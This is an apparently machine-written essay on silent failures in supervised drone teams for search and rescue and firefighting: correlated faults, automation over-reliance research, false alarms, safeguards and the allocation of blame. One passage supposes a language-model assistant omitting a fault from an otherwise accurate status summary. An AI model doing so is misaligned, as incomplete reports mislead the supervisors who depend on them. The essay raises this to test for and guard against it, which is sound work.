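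An outdated fire edge puts people at risk more directly. If flames cross dry grass at 6 kilometres an hour, a picture that froze four minutes ago shows the edge 400 metres behind its real position. If the commander then sends a crew to a road 300 metres ahead of the displayed edge, the real edge will already have passed that road.

When a drone relays radio signals from others beyond a ridge, losing it can cut off several video feeds at once. If the link fails completely, the control station should raise an alarm. A partial failure is more dangerous because the relay might still pass on the short status messages but not the video. Every drone beyond the ridge would then look healthy on the map while the supervisor saw only old pictures. A backup relay would help, as long as it did not depend on the same transmitter or sit behind the same hill.

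When a drone is in the path of a crewed aircraft, even two minutes is too long to wait for the supervisor's next check, because a helicopter at 100 knots covers about 6 kilometres in that time. The aircrew are at risk, and they may not see a small drone in smoke. If the drone's reported position is wrong, the supervisor might still see a safe gap on the map. Collision avoidance therefore can't rely on one person's regular checks. The commander may also have to keep aircraft away until somebody finds the drone, which leaves the crews below without water drops.

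### Deaths and robot teams

No death in these documented cases was traced to an unnoticed failure in a supervised robot team. The Channel search used crewed craft, and the Air France search had no survivors to save. The tilted cameras during the Hurricane Ian response are a closer example, but each drone had its own pilot, and the recorded loss was a day's mapping data.

A lack of reported deaths from undetected robot failures would be weak evidence that robot teams are safe. Robot teams rarely took part in the disaster responses documented up to 2021, so there were few chances for such a death to happen. Peña Queralta and colleagues found that most results on partly autonomous rescue teams came from simulations or simplified scenarios.

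Such a death could also be hard to trace to the failure. If a walker's body turns up in an area that a drone searched, people may assume that trees hid the walker or that the walker moved there later. To discover that the drone's camera had frozen, someone would have to keep the video and compare it with the flight path. Services that use robot teams should make this comparison whenever they find a missing person in an area they had marked as searched.

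### Searching an area twice

A good argument for large teams is that a service can search the same ground more than once, so one failure may matter less than it would with a single drone. If each drone has a 10% chance of a dead camera and otherwise a probability of detection (POD) of 0.80, one search has a 28% chance of missing a person who is there. The chance that two searches by different drones both miss the person is only 8%, if the drones fail independently.

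The benefit is much smaller if a single fault would blind every drone. The table shows the chance of missing a person who is there, assuming the same 10% chance of a fault.

| Number of searches | Each drone fails independently | One fault blinds every drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 8% | 14% |
| 3 | 2% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |

The last column never falls below 10%, however many drones fly. The Air France analysts also had to consider whether the two beacons would fail together. They gave each an 80% chance of surviving the crash and assumed that the ships would detect a working one 90% of the time. The chance of detecting at least one was 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, but 0.72 if they survived or failed together. Because the beacons might have been close together, the analysts weighted 0.72 three times as heavily as 0.92 and used 0.77. They came to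 believe that both beacons had failed, in which case even 0.77 was too high.

Drones of the same model carry the same software, so a bug like the one in the Hurricane Ian response can spoil several missions. Gusts, smoke, interference with satellite positioning or a poorly trained image detector could also affect a whole team. Even if every drone works, a person under a thick tree is hidden from any camera that looks straight down. A second search therefore helps most when it uses a different drone model, sensor or camera angle.

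Overlap need not halve the ground covered. In training slides, the Mountaineer Area Rescue Group (2012) gives the mathematician Bernard Koopman's formula for a random search,

POD = 1 − e^(−C),

where C is coverage, the area effectively searched divided by the total area. Imagine two drones with two areas to search, each with enough flying time to give one area a coverage of 2. The service could assign one area to each drone, or have each drone search both areas at a coverage of 1. If both cameras work, the POD is 86% in either case. With a 10% chance that each camera is dead, it is 78% when the drones work separately and 81% when they share. The bigger gain is that the chance of an area getting no working camera at all falls from 10% to 1%. Drones that share could fly alternate lanes, at the cost of some extra travel and more risk of getting in each other's way.

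Sharing does not protect against a fault common to both drones, but a known target can reveal one. During the sonar search for the Air France wreck, the equipment picked up objects as small as oil drums, which assured the analysts that it was working. A rescue service could place a volunteer or a heated dummy in the search area. If the drones fly over this target and report nothing, the supervisor knows not to mark the area as searched.

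## Whether an artificial monitor reduces missed failures overall

An artificial team member monitors each drone alongside the human supervisor. How much this helps depends on whether the software and the supervisor miss different failures. Critics expect them to miss the same ones because of over-reliance, in which supervisors check less than they should because they believe the software is checking.

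One argument against artificial monitors is that people check less when software checks too, and that software always misses some failures. If the supervisor has stopped looking for those failures, nobody notices them, although a supervisor working alone might have. Software almost certainly does miss some failures, but only experiments can show how much less people check and how many of the missed failures they would have noticed alone.

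### How over-reliance changes the detection rate

Suppose a supervisor working alone notices 50% of failures and the assistant detects 90%. If the supervisor acts on every alarm, the two together detect

D = a + (1 − a)r,

where a is the share of failures that the assistant detects and r is the share of the rest that the supervisor notices. If the supervisor checks as carefully as before and the two miss failures independently, r is 0.5 and D is 95%. If the supervisor relies on the assistant and notices only 10% of what it misses, D is 91%. Over-reliance then costs four percentage points, which is small beside the gain from having the assistant.

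The result is much worse for failures that the assistant cannot sense at all, such as a frozen camera when it checks only batteries and weather. For these a is zero, so detection falls from 50% to 10%. The overall rate depends on how common they are:

| Share of failures the assistant cannot sense | Supervisor alone | With assistant, no over-reliance | With assistant and over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
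| 0% | 50% | 95% | 91% |
| 20% | 50% | 86% | 75% |
| 40% | 50% | 77% | 59% |
| 60% | 50% | 68% | 42% |

When supervisors over-rely on the assistant, their detection rate rises by 41 percentage points for failures it can sense and falls by 40 points for the rest. The assistant therefore does harm overall only if more than 41/81, or about half, of all failures are ones it cannot sense.

That threshold applies when all failures are equally serious. If missing a frozen camera is five times as serious as missing a bad battery, the assistant does harm once it cannot sense about 17% of failures.

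However, a lone supervisor may well notice far fewer than half of silent failures. At Hurricane Ian, none of the three pilots with tilted cameras noticed the fault. If a lone supervisor would notice only 15% of the failures that the assistant cannot sense, over-reliance can lower that figure by only five points, and these failures would have to make up about 89% of the total before the assistant did harm. Over-reliance is most dangerous where people are good at catching faults by themselves, so an assistant may be riskier for someone who constantly watches one drone's video than for a commander with 50 drones and no video.

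Even when supervisors don't over-rely on the assistant, both can miss the same failures because some are hard for both to detect. Suppose half of all failures are easy, and the assistant detects all of them and the supervisor 80%. The other half are hard, and the assistant detects 80% and the supervisor 20%. Their average detection rates are still 90% and 50%, but together they detect 92% of failures instead of 95%. A service that measures a combined rate below 95% therefore can't conclude from this alone that its supervisors have stopped checking.

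### Evidence that people check less

In their drone experiment with different alarms, Wickens and colleagues also tracked the pilots' eyes. During quiet periods, pilots without an alarm looked at the gauges 13% of the time, compared with 5.7% for pilots with a perfect alarm. So people do check less when software checks for them, which was reasonable here because the alarm never missed a failure. The pilots with the alarm spent more time looking at the camera view, 59% compared with 50%, but they found 82% of the camouflaged objects there, compared with 89% for pilots without an alarm. That difference may be due to chance, but the extra looking had no visible benefit.

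To measure over-reliance, researchers need software that usually works and then fails. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013) note that people sometimes over-rely on software that has worked for a long time before its first failure. They cite a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and others, in which people did simulated flying tasks while software monitored the engine gauges. People detected about a third of the failures the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing.

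One third is well above the 10% in the example, and with r at that value, the assistant would do harm only if it could not sense about 72% of failures. But the software in that experiment missed failures regularly, and a supervisor whose assistant has been right for months may check less than those participants did.

Reliance can also change during a watch. The students in Wohleber et al.'s study at first accepted the software's advice on the tank photographs more often than its accuracy justified, but by the end they accepted it too rarely. They also reported a higher workload with the less reliable software, averaging 39.7 out of 100 compared with 32.3, perhaps because poor advice takes effort to check.

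### Misses and false alarms

Researchers distinguish between reliance, which means trusting a silent alarm and attending to something else, and compliance, which means responding promptly when the alarm sounds. One would expect people to rely less on an alarm that misses failures and comply less with one that gives false alarms.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students in an experiment that did not involve drones. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. After some practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds each. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the trials.

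One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect. The percentages for the two imperfect alarms combine the results that Dixon and colleagues give separately for correct and incorrect alarms:

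| Alarm | Failures that students reported | Normal trials that students reported as failures | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | not given | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 96% | 7% | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 30% | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 96% | 18% | 2.61 |

The students whose alarm missed most failures caught 95% of the missed ones themselves. This is the opposite of what the over-reliance argument implies, though these students also reported many failures that had not happened. They responded to true alarms in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as the group with the perfect alarm, while the students with many false alarms took about 1.7 seconds.

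False alarms also made people rely less on the alarm. Even while the alarm was silent, the students in that group did worse at the joystick task than those with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge although their alarm never missed a failure. In the drone experiment, pilots whose alarm gave more false alarms spent 11.3% of quiet periods on the gauges, almost as much as pilots with no alarm. An assistant that gives many false alarms may therefore save the supervisor very little attention.

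Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. Their result supports this for people who already know that an alarm misses failures, but a supervisor in a real search may not know. The supervisor will soon recognize a false alarm, but nobody may ever discover a miss. In this experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show the students whether they were right, which kept reminding them to check. A supervisor who overlooks a frozen camera gets no such correction and may go on believing that the assistant catches everything.

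False alarms can also undo an assistant's benefit if supervisors stop acting on the real ones. Let c be the share of correct alarms that the supervisor acts on in time, so that

D = ac + (1 − a)r.

With a at 0.9 and r at 0.1, the assistant is worse than no assistant if c is below about 54%, which could happen. In the drone experiment, the false-alarm-prone system sounded for nine of the ten failures, yet the pilots noticed only 42% of failures that occurred when they were busy. The students doing the joystick task, however, responded to 93% of true alarms, possibly because they had only two tasks and at least 18 seconds to answer.

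False alarms become more of a burden as a robot team grows. If each drone gives a false alarm every two hours, a supervisor of four drones handles two an hour, and a supervisor of 40 handles 20. Busy pilots in the drone experiment took about 23 seconds to respond, and at that rate 20 false alarms would take up nearly eight minutes of each hour.

More recent work still studies conventional aids. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, studied how the type of error software makes affects people in a simulated task of keeping drones from colliding. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, writes that this research shows the type of error systematically changes how people depend on the software. Yamani also objects that the error rates in earlier experiments, about 30%, were unrealistically high. If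 he is right, those experiments probably exaggerate how much people distrust a good assistant and understate how much they over-rely on it.

None of these alarms used a language model, so the results may not carry over to an assistant that does. The researchers could tell participants whether to expect misses or false alarms. But a language model that summarises the state of a robot team could make both mistakes, and it could leave a fault out of an otherwise accurate summary. A supervisor would find that omission harder to notice than a silent alarm because the rest of the summary would suggest a thorough check. An experiment would have to include such omissions to measure over-reliance on the assistant.

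### When software also recommends what to do

An assistant that diagnoses a problem and proposes a response takes over more of the supervisor's work than a buzzer does, which researchers call a higher degree of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms as an example. An alarm that names the specific problem has a higher degree of automation than a general alarm, and one that also advises a response has a higher degree still.

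Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on how automation affects the people using it. With more automation, people generally performed better and had less work as long as the software functioned properly. But they knew less about what was going on and did worse when the software failed. These problems were most likely to appear when software went from analysing information to choosing actions.

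NASA's wildfire assistant crosses that line because it selects a play for the pilot to order. The 18 experiments suggest that its pilots might cope worse with a failure the assistant missed, but NASA's study did not include such a failure. The experiments do not show that pilots would miss more failures in total. An assistant can make people worse at handling the failures it misses and still reduce the total number that go undetected, as in the example where detection rises from 50% to 91%.

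Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from such experiments can predict how people will perform in a complex system. They think the behaviour of such systems is essentially unpredictable. That seems too pessimistic for simple questions, such as whether people look at a gauge less often. But their doubt is a good reason for a fire service to test an assistant with its own supervisors instead of relying on an average from other kinds of work.

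### A planner that assumes every vehicle works

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues examined what happens when people accept everything software proposes. Participants supervised a simulated team of three drones, one of them armed, and an unmanned boat that searched for moving targets. The vehicles divided the work by auction. Each one bid according to how much a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task.

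The planner accounted for uncertainty about where the targets were, but not about the vehicles' health, their abilities or whether they would complete their tasks. Such a planner would keep assigning search areas to a drone with a broken camera.

The software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. The supervisor could accept it, change it or order a search of a particular area. Only nine of the 31 participants consistently reviewed the plans when prompted, as instructed. Those nine changed about 30% of the plans. The researchers compared these nine participants' results with those of an operator who deliberately accepted every plan and never added a search.

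The nine participants found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, and at least 20% more at every interval. They also covered up to 30% more ground at the two shorter intervals, but not at the longest. They were no better at keeping track of targets already found, a task that depends on fast calculation. They were busy 44% of the time on average, so they did not seem overloaded.

The obedient operator's results show how much complete over-reliance on a planner can hurt performance. But the 50% figure applies only to the nine participants who worked well with the software. Cummings and colleagues left the other 22 out of the comparison, who ignored some or all of the prompts and did significantly worse. A fire service therefore can't assume that its average supervisor would improve on the plan by as much.

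The experiment shows that people can improve a search by questioning a plan, but it did not test whether they notice failures, because the researchers assumed that no vehicle could be destroyed. A supervisor can't question a plan because of a failed camera without knowing that the camera has failed.

### Four ways to limit over-reliance

An assistant can show how likely a problem is instead of only sounding an alarm or staying silent. Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009) tested such graded alarms in *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*. One hundred students flew one simulated drone and made decisions about releasing a weapon. Their decisions were most accurate with the graded alarms. A supervisor with several drones could use these alarms to decide which drone to check first.

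A confidence score cannot reveal failures that the software does not sense. If the picture freezes on an empty hillside, a detector may report with high confidence that nobody is there. The display should therefore distinguish "nobody found" from "no new picture".

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) raises a similar concern about drones that help decide which casualties need treatment first. He cites a test in which a drone-based system for measuring heart rate failed in a third of recordings. A single score can hide such failures, so he wants displays to show conflicting data and areas the sensors could not cover.

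Another remedy is to state what the assistant does not monitor, for example with the line "Picture updates: not checked" next to the video. The joystick experiment provides some support, because the students who knew their alarm would miss failures caught nearly all of them. However, the 32 misses that followed the warning may have influenced them more than the warning itself. Extra checking can also interfere with other tasks, as the pilots with a miss-prone alarm found fewer objects on the ground. At half a minute per picture, checking 40 drones takes 20 minutes, so for a large team it would be better to automate the missing check than to remind the supervisor about it.

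Fire services can also plant test failures, but to measure over-reliance they have to keep the assistant silent about some of them. If it reports every planted failure, supervisors learn only that it works and may check even less. About 20 planted failures with the assistant running but silent, and 20 with it switched off, would usually be enough to tell a supervisors' detection rate of 10% from one of 50%. Parasuraman's result also suggests that planted failures could keep supervisors checking, since participants whose software varied in reliability caught far more of its misses, although they were not supervising robots.

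The fourth remedy is to add a check that uses different sensors. Suppose a second program detects 60% of the failures that the assistant cannot sense, and the supervisor still notices only 10% of the rest. Detection of those failures then rises from 10% to 64%. The second check must use different data from the first, because two programs that analyse the same frozen video will both miss a person who has just walked into view. A program could instead compare images from an ordinary camera and a heat camera. Each added check produces more false alarms, so a service should start with the faults that would do the most harm.

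None of this evidence comes from experiments testing whether a remedy reduces joint misses in a robot team. The best field evidence for an independent check comes from the data managers in the Hurricane Ian response, but they saw the files only after the drones had landed, which would be too late for someone in cold water.

### Who answers for a failure that both miss

Suppose a camera freezes, the assistant gives no warning, the supervisor doesn't notice, and a walker dies in an area marked as searched. Longo warns that the supervisor may then become a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the system who takes the blame for a failure that many people helped to cause. His literature review is part of a Dutch project that develops drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services.

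Longo describes four gaps in responsibility, based on earlier work by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. There may be nobody others can fairly blame, nobody who can explain the decision, nobody who explains it to the public, or nobody with the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. Over-reliance creates the last gap when the supervisor thinks the assistant is checking the cameras and the assistant's designers think the supervisor is.

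Longo also argues that people can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change what it does, access to the relevant information, self-control, and suitable intentions. The supervisor in this example could have sent another drone but may have had no practical way to learn that the first one's camera had frozen. It would be unfair to blame the supervisor as if the fault had been obvious.

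Longo would divide the duties by role. Engineers should make the display show uncertainty honestly. The supervisor should monitor the robots, interpret the results and step in when necessary. The mission commander should set the goals and the acceptable risk, and the organisation should provide training and procedures. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly traces excessive trust in software to technical design and organisations as well as users. A division of duties helps only if somebody has the specific job of making sure that the pictures are current. Otherwise everyone can meet their general duties and still miss a frozen camera.

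Aviation law places much more responsibility on one person. In the United States, Part 107 makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and gives that person final authority over it. The pilot must also ensure that a loss of control for any reason would not create an undue hazard to people, property or other aircraft. Part 91 also makes the pilot in command directly responsible, and neither rule transfers that responsibility to an assistant that failed to give a warning. In the European Union, Regulation 2019/947 gives duties to both the remote pilot and the organisation that runs the flight, which must provide procedures and ensure that its pilots are competent.

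These duties mainly concern safe flight. If a drone with a faulty position estimate hits a helicopter, investigators will ask whether the pilot met these duties. But if a drone misses the walker because its camera froze, the pilot may not have broken any aviation rule, since the drone still flew safely. Liability for the death would then depend on other law, such as negligence, and on any protection it gives to emergency services.

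Investigators would need to know what the assistant was checking, what the display showed and when the supervisor last had a reason to look. Longo points out that logs often record that a person approved something but not what the person could have known. If the log entry is only "area cleared by supervisor", something that both the assistant and the supervisor missed would look like the supervisor's mistake alone.

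A better log would also help to distinguish kinds of error. A supervisor who missed the frozen picture while dealing with three other alarms was overloaded. One who ignored a required check broke a rule. Another may have skipped optional checks to search more ground, which colleagues could reasonably defend. Punishing all three in the same way would discourage people from reporting misses, and the department needs those reports to correct the assistant.

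If the department assigns 40 drones to one supervisor because an assistant shares the monitoring, the supervisor no longer has time to check every camera. The department made that staffing decision before the search began, so it should also bear much of the responsibility when both the assistant and the supervisor miss a failure.
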